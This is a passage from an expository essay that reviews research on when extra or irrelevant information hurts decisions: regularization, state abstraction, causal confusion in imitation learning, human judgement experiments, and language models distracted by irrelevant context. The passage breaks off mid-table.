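The squared penalty is smaller when the same total weight is spread over many features. One weight of 1 has a squared penalty of 1, while a hundred weights of 0.01 have a combined squared penalty of 0.01. The absolute penalty is 1 in both cases. An L1 learner therefore tends to set many weights to exactly zero, so it filters out some features itself.

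Ng proves that if some rule using only a few features predicts well, a learner with L1 regularization can do nearly as well with a number of examples that grows logarithmically with the total number of features. With L2 regularization, at least one problem with a single relevant feature requires a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the total number of features. Going from 10 features to 1,000 triples a logarithmic requirement and multiplies a proportional one by 100.

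The second result covers every *rotationally invariant* method, meaning one whose predictions stay the same when the columns are replaced with a rotated mixture of them. Such a method can't benefit from the fact that one of the original columns holds the answer. Ng's list of these methods includes neural networks that start from random weights with no preferred direction and most support vector machines, but not decision trees that split on one column at a time.

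In Ng's experiments, the learner got 100 examples with up to 1,000 features, only one of which mattered. As the number of features grew, the error stayed low with L1 regularization but quickly approached 50% with L2. The pattern was similar when three features mattered, and when every feature mattered but each had half the weight of the one before.

A filter that deletes the irrelevant columns would therefore help the L2 learner a lot in this experiment and the L1 learner very little. Recoding the columns could even do harm. Principal component analysis, a common way of compressing data, mixes all the original columns, and any method that starts with it is on Ng's list of rotationally invariant methods. The lower limit is a worst case, though, and L1 has this advantage only when a few columns, as given, are enough.

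Sometimes a designer knows before any data arrive that certain differences between inputs don't matter. For example, a cup is the same cup from another angle or in another light. Soatto (2008), in *Steps Toward a Theory of Visual Information*, calls such differences *nuisances* and compares ways of handling them. A program can average over all possible angles each time it makes a decision, or it can turn every image to a standard angle beforehand. Standardising can't help an ideal decision maker, but it reduces the computation needed at decision time.

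Standardising may also let a program learn from less data, since it no longer needs examples from every angle. Some nuisances can't be standardised away. If a box hides half of the cup, no processing of that one image recovers the hidden half, so Soatto proposes moving the camera.

### Merging situations in reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. At each step it observes its situation, called a "state", and chooses an action, which brings a reward and leads to a new state. *State abstraction* means treating several states as one. For example, a warehouse robot might group the 1,000 levels of its battery gauge into ten bands.

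Merging battery levels into bands lets the robot apply what it learns at one level to the others in the same band. But if the best action differs within a band, the robot can no longer choose correctly at every level.

Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound that separates these two effects. Their agent estimates a model of the merged situations from a fixed set of data and follows the best policy for that model. Its *loss* is the most total reward it can lose, from any starting situation, compared with the best possible policy. Rewards lie between 0 and R, and each step into the future multiplies their value by a discount factor γ below 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

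loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ)² × (approximation error + estimation error)

approximation error = ε_R + γ R ε_T / (2(1 − γ))

estimation error = R/(1 − γ) × √( ln(2mk/δ) / (2n) )

Here ε_R is the largest gap between the expected reward in a situation and the average for its group, and ε_T is the corresponding gap in the chances of moving to each group next. There are m groups and k actions, and n is the number of records the agent has for the group-action pair it has tried least.

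Suppose the robot has two possible actions and 20,000 records spread evenly over battery levels and actions, with R = 1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. If it keeps all 1,000 levels separate, it has 10 records for each level and action, and the estimation error is 7.5. With ten bands, it has 1,000 records for each band and action, and the estimation error is 0.58. If merging makes the expected rewards wrong by up to 0.1 and introduces no other error, the bands' total error is 0.68, compared with 7.5 for the separate levels. By this measure, the separate levels become the better choice only once the robot has about 96 million records.

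These figures are useful only for comparison. Multiplying the total for the bands by 2/(1 − γ)² gives an upper bound of about 136 on the robot's loss, but the most it could lose is 10. Jiang and colleagues therefore use the bound as a proxy for the loss when they rank abstractions.

They also show that the agent can choose its own level of detail. It starts with two abstractions from an expert, a coarse one and a finer one that subdivides the coarse one's groups. It estimates the value of each action using the coarse abstraction, then checks these values against the data grouped by the finer one. If the mismatch is more than twice the finer abstraction's estimation error, the agent switches to the finer one. Otherwise it keeps the coarse one. The resulting guarantee is within a factor proportional to 1/(1 − γ) of the better of the two abstractions' bounds. The agent can therefore receive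 the full record and simplify it only as much as the amount of data requires, but an expert still has to suggest sensible groupings.

### Too much detail for a new task

Fine detail can hurt even an agent that has learned its training task perfectly, if it later faces a larger task. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study this with a version of the children's game "hot and cold". The agent moves up, down, left or right on an endless grid. It can't see its position and observes only whether its last move took it closer to the goal ("warm") or farther away ("cold").

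The agent started within three steps of the goal in training, but up to 50 steps away in the test. It remembered only its most recent moves and the responses to them. Mustakim and Lehnert listed every such history that could occur in training and counted how often each move was the best one after it, so the agent had no sampling error. In the test, it chose moves in proportion to these counts, or at random if its history wasn't listed.

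An agent that remembered four steps made the fewest mistakes. With only one or two, it often couldn't tell which way the goal lay. With more than four, it made more mistakes, and almost all of the additional ones came from histories that were missing from the table. They were missing because a long history records where the agent is, and the agent never visited places far from the goal in training. A short history records little more than a direction, which is useful anywhere on the grid.

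In a second task, the agent sees a sign pointing left or right and then walks down a blank corridor to the goal. An agent that remembers only the sign reaches the goal from any distance, but one that acts on its full history soon starts choosing at random, because it never saw such long blank histories in training.

A formula from the paper indicates how fast the problem can grow. Suppose the agent has m abstract states and trains for T steps, and the frequencies with which it visits them in training and in the test are unrelated random draws. The share of test time it can expect to spend in abstract states it never visited in training is then

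(m − 1) / (T + m − 1)

After 1,000 training steps, this is 0.7% for 8 abstract states and 50% for 1,000.

The two experiments don't establish Mustakim and Lehnert's suggestion that this kind of generalization requires restricting agents to a small number of abstract states. The failures occur because the agent moves at random whenever its history has no exact match in the table. If it instead dropped the oldest steps from an unfamiliar history until the rest matched an entry, it could use long histories where they help and short ones elsewhere. Mustakim and Lehnert also chose the abstractions by hand and leave open how an agent could learn them.

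### Causal confusion

In the examples from Trunk and Ng, the irrelevant features do less damage as data accumulate, but extra data may not help in *imitation learning*, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two neural networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recordings well. But when this network drives, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so it fails to brake for a pedestrian.

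Ordinary testing on recordings misses the problem. Suppose the human driver repeatedly drives for 180 frames of video and then brakes for 20. A program that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only when the driver switches between driving and braking, which happens twice every 200 frames, so it is right 99% of the time. A program that bases its actions on the road and is right 97% of the time scores lower, even though the first program would never brake if it controlled the car and started out driving.

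de Haan and colleagues tested this in two simulated control tasks and three Atari video games. They trained networks with the same design on the same demonstrations, with one difference: some networks also saw the expert's previous action. In the control tasks it was added to the list of numbers that made up the input, and in the games it was a small symbol on the screen. Every network predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. When they took control, those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In the game Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better than the other networks and still scored lower.

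For a more realistic case, they reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game GTA V, with or without a record of where the car had just been:

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

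The history improved predictions but made driving worse on all three measures. The size of the difference is uncertain because the ranges for interventions and collisions are wide and overlap.

A car's recent path is also useful for driving, so deleting it removes helpful information. De Haan and colleagues instead look for the inputs that the expert responds to. They train one network on inputs with randomly chosen parts blanked out, along with a record of which parts are missing. This produces a policy for every possible selection of inputs. They then run the network with different selections, record the total reward from each run, and use a regression to find which inputs raise or lower the reward.

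In the two control tasks, this method identified the right inputs after tens of attempts. In Pong and one of the other games, it did as well as a comparable network that had never seen the previous action. Using an expert's answers about disputed cases instead of measured rewards, the method improved performance in the control tasks but was ineffective in the Atari games.

The method needs inputs that come in separable parts. For the games, a second network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered performance somewhat. In one control task, the total reward after choosing inputs by expert queries fell from −140 to −165 when the inputs were rotated so that each number mixed relevant and irrelevant information.

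The final policy filters its inputs and then applies a decision rule. The recordings alone could not reliably identify the right filter, because the misleading input predicted the expert's actions so well. The information needed to choose the filter came from trying things out or from asking the expert.

### Later remedies and recent experiments

Later methods did not need those trials. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses only imitators that repeat the previous action, a narrower but common form of the problem. The learner can train entirely on recordings because its designers already know which input misleads it.

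Other researchers left the misleading input in place and changed how the agent makes decisions. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) describes an agent that learns from an expert and also plans ahead before each action. With misleading inputs present, the other imitation methods tested failed, while the planning agent was much more robust in every environment. By planning, the agent can detect that copying its last action leads to a bad outcome. As with the L1 learner, a better method removes much of the need to filter the inputs.

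Programs that learn what people want can also mistake correlates for causes. The 2022 survey *Causal Machine Learning* describes experiments in which robots inferred a reward function from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. In all three tasks, the inferred reward function relied on features that merely accompanied the preferred behaviour, even after many comparisons.

The problem persists in robotics. *CIVIL* (2025) discusses a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which fails once somebody moves the bowl away from the cup.

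*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) applies an approach like that of de Haan and colleagues to a transformer, a more modern type of network. The system learns which parts of its observations to use, and it outperformed the same kind of network without this step. When given the complete observation, it succeeded only 2% of the time.

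That 2% is weak evidence that irrelevant information does harm. The paper suggests two causes: the amount of irrelevant data and the system's lack of training on complete observations. The second might explain the result even if the irrelevant data were harmless. A fair test would compare the system with a network trained on complete observations from the start, as de Haan and colleagues did with their Atari players.

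It is unclear how far these results carry over to large pretrained models. Mustakim and Lehnert used lookup tables, and de Haan and colleagues trained separate networks for each task. A large model already has knowledge from a vast amount of other data, including some knowledge of which details usually matter. That should reduce the harm from having few examples, much as knowing how fast the features weaken keeps the learner from failing in Trunk's problem. It protects less against causal confusion if people then fine-tune the model on a narrow set of demonstrations. If the brake light and the braking always occur together in those demonstrations, the model can only use its earlier knowledge to work out which one causes the other. Irrelevant text in a prompt is a different problem, because the model's weights do not change as it processes the prompt.

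## Experiments on people given more or less information

An agent that can ignore a useless fact loses nothing by seeing it. To test whether people can ignore such facts, psychologists give some participants useful facts and others the same facts plus extra information.

### Interviews on top of grades

Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, asked 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to predict another student's average grade for one semester. Each participant first interviewed that student for 20 minutes. In these interviews, 25 participants could ask anything, and the other 51 could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. Participants then learned the student's average grade from earlier semesters, and that this figure was by itself the best statistical predictor at the university. Finally, 68 of the participants made the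 same kind of prediction for a second student, whom they had not interviewed.

Predictions made without an interview correlated with actual grades at 0.61, and predictions made after an interview at 0.31. Participants would have reached 0.65 by repeating the earlier grade average.

The interviews seem to have added little but noise. Predictions made after an interview still followed the earlier average fairly closely, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.67. Multiplying those figures by 0.65, the correlation between the earlier average and the actual grades, gives the accuracy expected if everything else in the predictions had been unrelated to the outcome. That would be a correlation between 0.34 and 0.44, and the observed correlation was slightly lower, at 0.31.

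For 26 of the participants limited to two-answer questions, the interviewee secretly switched halfway through to nonsense answers, chosen by a rule based on the first letters of the last two words in each question. The interviews carried on normally, and these participants' predictions were no worse than those of the two groups given honest answers. They also rated the interview's usefulness at 3.31 out of 4, against 3.00 and 3.12 in the other groups, a difference that could be due to chance.

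The experiment had many interviewers but only five interviewees, who supplied seven semester grades between them. Participants also always made the prediction without an interview last, after practising on the other one. In a second study, 64 participants watched recorded interviews of eight students, and the interviews did no harm. The correlation was 0.28 with an interview and 0.26 without. Earlier grades were much less predictive for these eight students (0.37), so the interviews had less room to reduce accuracy. When Dana and colleagues pooled the two studies, interviews still significantly lowered accuracy.

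People do not expect this. Of 169 other students who read a description of the first experiment, 57% said they would rather have an interview with random answers than no interview.

*Overconfidence in personnel selection* (Kausel, Culbertson and Madrid, 2016) reports two studies of people whose jobs include hiring. Scientific American described one in which hiring managers saw pairs of profiles based on real airline employees and tried to pick the better one. All of them saw scores on tests of intelligence and conscientiousness, and some also saw interview scores. *Using narratives and numbers in performance prediction* (Niessen, Kausel and Neumann, 2022) reports that the interview scores lowered accuracy because the managers gave them too much weight and the tests too little. The managers saw the interview only as a score, so a long or confusing conversation can't be the whole explanation.

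### Attempts to repeat the dilution effect

Dana and colleagues attribute their result to the *dilution effect*, which psychologists first reported around 1981. In those experiments, adding irrelevant details to a useful fact made people rely less on it. For example, people predict a very high grade for a student if they know only that the student has excellent marks, but a grade closer to average if they are also told that the student is cheerful.

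*Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* (Highhouse, Freier and colleagues, 2022) reports a preregistered test of whether irrelevant details make people's predictions less extreme. The 796 participants predicted a student's grades from useful information that pointed clearly to either high or low grades, presented alone or with irrelevant details added. Predictions were no less extreme with the irrelevant details.

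This failure weakens the explanation more than the finding about interviews. Dilution makes a prediction less extreme, which can make it more accurate if it was too extreme to begin with. Dana and colleagues measured accuracy instead, and their participants had a face-to-face conversation, which is probably harder to ignore than a written remark about cheerfulness.

Niessen and colleagues tested whether the form in which people receive weak information affects their predictions. In their preregistered experiment, 68 Dutch psychology students predicted how applicants to their own programme would do. The students always saw the applicant's school grades and admission test score, which they knew were good predictors, and a personal statement, which they knew was a poor one. Each student made ten predictions using the full text of the statements, ten using their own ratings of the statements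 from about a week earlier, and ten using somebody else's ratings. The students gave the full text somewhat more weight than the ratings, but their predictions were equally accurate in all three cases. The experiment had no condition without the statement, so we can't tell from it whether removing the statement would have helped.

### Team names and confidence

Extra information can also make people more confident but less accurate. Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, ran four experiments in which people predicted the results of professional basketball games. All participants saw each team's win record and the half-time score, and half also saw the teams' names. Basketball fans were more confident when they knew the names and believed that the names improved their predictions. But knowing the names lowered participants' accuracy by leading them to rely less on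 the statistics, partly because they favoured familiar teams against the odds. When fans bet real money, those who knew the names earned less.

An ideal forecaster could use a team's name to look up injuries, past meetings and home advantage. The participants could have used some of this too, but the name also reminded them of things that had little bearing on the result. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* reports a similar effect in people who were given no extra facts. When they predicted details of a game before predicting the winner, they gave less weight to the information that best predicted who would win, probably because the details were fresh in their minds. The experiments ruled out fatigue and inattention as causes.

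In three studies, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found that people's confidence grew more than their accuracy as they received more relevant information. A rise in confidence does not by itself mean that the information did harm. If accuracy also rises, the extra information is still worth having, as long as somebody corrects for the overconfidence. Asking people whether more information helped them is a poor test, because people who feel better informed may be deciding worse.

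### Deciding on one good reason

Some psychologists argue that ignoring information is often a good strategy in itself. The best-known example is a rule called *take-the-best*, from the work of Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger and knows a few facts, or cues, about each, such as whether it is a capital or has an international airport. The rule has three steps:

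1. Rank the cues by *validity*. A cue's validity is how often it points to the right city among the pairs in which it tells the two apart.
2. Check the most valid cue. If only one city has the feature, choose the city that the cue favours and stop.
3. If the cue does not tell the cities apart, move to the next one. If no cue does, guess.

According to *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026), simple rules of this kind match or beat strategies that use every cue on a wide range of problems. Take-the-best ignores most cues, so this looks like a case where less information is better.

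The result is less surprising given that take-the-best is itself a way of weighting all the cues. If three cues have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the second and third together can never outweigh the first, so a vote with these weights always gives the same answer as take-the-best. A method that can use any weights can therefore do worse than take-the-best only if it chooses them badly, usually because it has too few past cases.

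For example, suppose three cues each favour one of two options and make independent errors. Cue A is right 80% of the time. Cues B and C are equally accurate, and a newcomer thinks their accuracy is equally likely to be 60% or 70%.

| Rule | B and C right 60% | B and C right 70% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow A alone | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Majority of the three cues | 74.4% | 82.6% | 78.5% |
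| Best weights, once B and C's accuracy is known | 80.0% | 82.6% | 81.3% |

On the first day, the newcomer should follow A alone, as take-the-best does. A full calculation with all three cues leads to the same choice, because the newcomer is so uncertain about B and C that A is more likely to be right even when both disagree with it. As cases accumulate, the same calculation can favor B and C over A if they turn out to be good enough. Someone who weighs all the cues using sensible prior beliefs therefore does as well as take-the-best at the start and may do better later. Similarly, in Trunk's example, shrinking the weak features gave fewer errors than deleting them.

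Bogdan offers a different reconciliation. In this model, an agent does best to stop after a limited number of cues if it is unsure how reliable its evidence is, and under certain conditions it makes the same choices as take-the-best. But the model includes a penalty for committing to a view of one's own reliability, and each further cue increases that penalty. An agent that cares only about being right has no such reason to stop.

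A narrower version of the claim that less is more is still useful. A person with little experience may do better with one good cue than with many cues whose weights they have to guess. Take-the-best also saves effort because it stops at the first cue that favors one option. Neither point is a reason to withhold cues from someone who weighs them well. Permanently deleting B and C would lower the newcomer's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points if those cues turned out to be right 70% of the time.

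### Seeing how a model works

One proposal for helping people who make decisions with a computer model is to show them how it reaches its predictions, so that they can catch its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online.

Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Each saw eight facts about an apartment and the price that a model predicted using a simple weighted sum. Some also saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others did not. The model used either two of the facts or all eight, but the researchers chose the apartments so that, with one exception, both versions gave the same rounded price. Any difference between the groups therefore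 came from how much of the model they saw.

The crucial test was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued the two extra bathrooms at $700,000, far too much for so small a home. People who could see the model's weights could have worked out what had gone wrong, but in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, they stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those who could not see them. The second experiment, with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

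For ordinary apartments, seeing the two-fact model's weights helped people guess its predictions but did not make them follow it more closely. Following it more closely would have helped, since people's own estimates were less accurate on average than the model's. People who saw all eight weights made the largest errors in the first two experiments, though Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

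They suggest that people were so busy with the numbers that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested this by warning half of them that the apartment was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again did worse than those who didn't. With it, people moved further from the model's price whether or not they saw the weights, and the difference between those two groups essentially disappeared.

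"Information overload" may be too strong a name for this, because the fourth experiment used only the two-fact model, and the extra material was a very short piece of arithmetic. Perhaps a price shown with its calculation looks better justified, and people who have followed the calculation see less reason to question it. The warning about the unusual layout might have removed either overload or this effect. Either way, it worked without hiding any information.

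### Judging first and reading the file later

The harm was also absent in the third experiment, which had 1,000 participants. They estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew that a model existed, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. Those who saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes about as well as those who did not. The procedure hid nothing from the first group, but it changed more than the order of the steps. Participants practised on three apartments instead of ten, and they no longer had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. In the first two experiments that guess stayed on the screen, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that it may have pulled the estimates of people who saw the weights towards the model's inflated price. In the third, people saw a reminder of their own first estimate instead. The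 fourth experiment had neither reminder, and the harm returned when participants weren't warned, so the guess can't be the whole explanation. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on mistaken AI advice if they had to make an initial decision first.

Some forensic laboratories follow a similar practice. When an examiner compares a fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's, they withhold details the comparison doesn't require, such as the suspect's confession, or release them only after the examiner has studied the print and recorded a judgement. The usual worry is that such details will lead the examiner to expect a match and therefore see one.

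Another reason for the practice applies even to an examiner who reasons perfectly. Suppose guilt and innocence start out equally likely. The print is four times as likely if the suspect is guilty, the confession is nine times as likely, and the two are independent given guilt or innocence. From the print alone, the examiner should be 80% sure of guilt, which is odds of 4 to 1. The court then adds the confession and reaches odds of 4 × 9, or 36 to 1. But if the examiner reads about the confession first, the examiner will already report 36 to 1. A court that takes this as a judgement of the print alone will multiply by nine again, counting the confession twice, and reach 324 to 1. The probability of innocence then falls from 1 in 37 to 1 in 325 without any new evidence.

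The examiner who knows about the confession gives a more accurate opinion on guilt. But the opinion of the examiner who doesn't know is more useful to the court, which already has the confession and needs to know what the print adds. Withholding the confession from the examiner keeps the two sources of evidence separate until the court combines them. The calculation doesn't show how often case details sway examiners, which only tests on working examiners can establish. Delaying the details is safer than withholding them permanently, because the examiner may later notice that one of them matters, and the first judgement stays on record.

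### Checking an AI's answers

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied people checking whether an AI's statements were true. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's chatbot Gemini and had trained raters establish which were accurate. A second AI system searched the web for evidence on each sentence, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people recruited online who worked without its help.

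The main experiments used the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident. It was right on only 60.5% of them, which was worse than people did. Ten separate groups, averaging about 72 people each, saw different parts of the AI's output while rating these sentences. All the groups could also do research online.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
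|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with explanation and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's own accuracy.)

The second view is a garbling of the third because it omits only the explanation and verdict. Raters with the third view could have ignored these additions, but they tended to accept the verdict, which helped them when it was right and hurt them considerably when it was wrong. Raters with the quotations alone did better than unassisted raters when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong.

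The evidence for the damage is stronger than the evidence that the shorter view is better overall. The drop when the verdict was wrong is very unlikely to be chance, but the difference in overall accuracy between the second and third views was not statistically significant. The second view was the only one of nine kinds of help that significantly beat no help. With nine independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about a fifth of the time.

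The better view should also depend on how often the AI is right. If raters kept responding as they do in the table, the view with the verdict would be better if the AI were right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some other views beat the quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident, but on those sentences the AI alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help.

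They therefore got their best results by having the AI rate the sentences it was confident about and settling the other 280 by a majority vote of people who saw the quotations. This was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% for people without help and 87.7% for the AI alone. They chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they measured accuracy on, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones. Some of the people who saw the quotations had also practised in earlier rounds.

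Giving raters less help did not always make them more accurate. Raters who saw the search results without the selected quotations were right 68.7% of the time, only slightly more often than raters without help. Another group saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, and was right 64.9% of the time. This group had about twice as much text as any other, and may have stopped reading it.

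In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Those who saw the AI's explanation and verdict still did much worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong. If they had accepted the verdicts only to save effort, as an inattentive agent would, the bonus should have led them to accept fewer wrong ones.

### From students to experts

When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 difficult sentences, the quotations no longer gave any significant benefit. The fullest view, which showed the AI's verdict, explanation and stated confidence, now made raters significantly less accurate than no help. Practice had therefore improved the raters' own judgement without teaching them to ignore a bad verdict, so they lost more when they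 deferred to the AI.

Evidence about experienced professionals is thinner. The hiring managers in the study by Kausel and colleagues made the same kind of mistake as students. Dana and colleagues also describe how a new law in 1979 forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 more applicants, whom it had first rejected largely because of their interviews. By the end of their training and a further year of work, these students had done as well as the others. So the school had learned nothing useful from the interviews, although experienced staff had conducted them. But this doesn't show that the school would have selected better without the interviews.

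Laboratory tasks can isolate the effect of extra information because researchers decide at random who gets it and know the right answers. But researchers also choose the extra information, often because they already know that it is weak or misleading. A study that does this measures how well people ignore such material and can't show how much of it a real case file contains. Most participants also have no special knowledge of the subject, whereas an expert may know which details to skip or may see meaning in a detail that a student would find irrelevant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that data scientists or specialists might respond differently from the laypeople they tested.

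Average accuracy can also hide the mistakes that matter most to an expert. Suppose interviews lead an employer to make five more ordinary mistakes in every hundred hires, each doing 1 unit of harm, but also reveal one disastrous candidate who would have done 20. The interviews prevent more harm than they cause, although a correlation between predicted and actual performance might make them look harmful. Dana and colleagues acknowledge that interviews could be valuable for this reason. They doubt that interviewers can tell real warning signs from false alarms, but their experiments did not test this.

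## Language models given relevant and irrelevant text

Researchers can isolate the effect of extra text better in language models than in people, because they can give a model the same question with and without a particular sentence, and the first attempt doesn't affect the second.

Extra text can lower a model's accuracy in three ways, which many tests do not separate. It may mislead the model, make the relevant passage hard to find, or do harm simply by making the input longer. Researchers isolate the first effect by adding one irrelevant sentence to a short problem, and the second by moving the relevant passage and changing nothing else. They isolate the effect of length by padding a problem with text that carries no information, though this is hard to do properly.

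### One irrelevant sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, started from 100 school arithmetic problems that models of the time could solve. To each problem they added one sentence with no bearing on the answer. In a problem about fairground tickets, for example, the sentence might give a neighbour's shoe size. One more sentence barely lengthens a problem and hides nothing in it. These are the results for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model:

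| How the model answered | Original problems | With an irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| One step-by-step solution | 95.0% | 72.4% |
| Majority of 20 such solutions | 96.0% | 88.1% |
| One solution, splitting the problem into parts | 94.0% | 77.5% |
| Majority of 20 solutions of that kind | 99.0% | 93.4% |

The researchers tested each of the 100 problems with different added sentences. When the model wrote a single step-by-step solution each time, it solved only 6 of the problems correctly in every version. Its accuracy was 63% when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 81% when it was about something else. Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%.

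The drop from 95% to 72% probably overstates the harm. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their methods had solved, and the same step-by-step prompt solved just 60% of a wider set. Some of the 95% therefore came from lucky wording, and almost any change to it would have lowered the score.

A year later, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, added clauses to math word problems that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With such clauses, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and that of the much smaller Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18.0%. Giving models eight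 worked solutions to the same problem with different numbers helped only some of the weaker models. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training instead of reasoning.

Another explanation is that people who write school exercises seldom mention a number for no reason, so its presence is some evidence that it matters. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a March 2026 test of this idea. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new clauses, and accuracy dropped as it had in the original study. GPT-5.5 then picked out the 117 clauses that no reasonable solver would use in the calculation. With those clauses, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which could be chance.

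This test used the 2024 version of GPT-4o, so progress in AI can't explain why the model's drop disappeared. Much of the original drop probably came from ambiguous clauses. But some of the old mistakes were unreasonable. For example, the question about Oliver's kiwis didn't ask for only the large ones. A sample of 117 is also too small to rule out a drop of a few points. And a model sorted the clauses, so it may have removed the ones that models tend to misread.

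Models can also learn to ignore distractions. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated arithmetic problems with a controlled amount of irrelevant material. This material affected both the steps models chose and their arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractors made models more accurate, including on types of problems they had not been trained on.

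### Text that competes with the answer

Plainly irrelevant sentences now do little harm in short arithmetic problems, but text that resembles the question still does. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added three kinds of text to questions from 11 existing tests: a random document, a random chat, or a passage that a model had written to look relevant without helping. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the plain average of the 11 scores was 80 without extra text. It fell to 74 with a random document, 67 with a random chat and 57 with a lookalike passage. (Lee and colleagues report a larger fall, from 77.8 to 48.0, because they use the harmonic mean, which gives low scores more weight.)

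The lookalike passages lowered scores by very different amounts. Gemini's score fell from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics and from 84 to 33 on one set of questions about several documents. A model can check a suggestion in mathematics by working through the problem, but when the answer has to come from documents, a convincing passage is hard to tell from evidence.

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked small open models for the code. Some of the surrounding statements gave the river a different code, and nothing marked the right one, so with n rival codes even an ideal reader could give the right code only a 1/(n + 1) chance. The table compares this chance with the typical probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of these models, assigned to the right code in texts of about 2,000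 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model's probability is shown as a share of what it assigned without the surrounding text.

| Rival codes for the river | Ideal reader | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 97% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 5 | 17% | 4% |

The model does much worse than it should, but a good part of the loss comes from the contradiction, which would affect any reader. Statements about the codes of other things, which are irrelevant, did almost no harm. Without a rival code, the five models in the study were right 97% to 100% of the time in texts of up to about 2,000 tokens.

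Liu explains the loss through *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each earlier token affects what it produces next. Each token gets a score s, and the share of attention that goes to the evidence is

e^(s_evidence) / (e^(s_evidence) + Σ e^(s_other))

If 1,000 unrelated tokens each score 10 below the evidence, the evidence keeps 96% of the attention. A single token with the same score as the evidence would halve that share. But 32,000 unrelated tokens would cut it to 41%, so by this formula length is harmless only if the model scores irrelevant text low enough. Across about 126,000 trials, the evidence's share of attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, depending on the model, while length explained at most 8%. Liu measured attention but did not alter it, so these figures don't establish that lost attention causes the errors.

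### Relevant text in an awkward place

The best-known experiment on position is by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave models up to 30 short passages from Wikipedia, exactly one of which contained the answer. They then moved that passage. These are the shares of correct answers for two models:

| What the model received | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 |
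|---|---|---|
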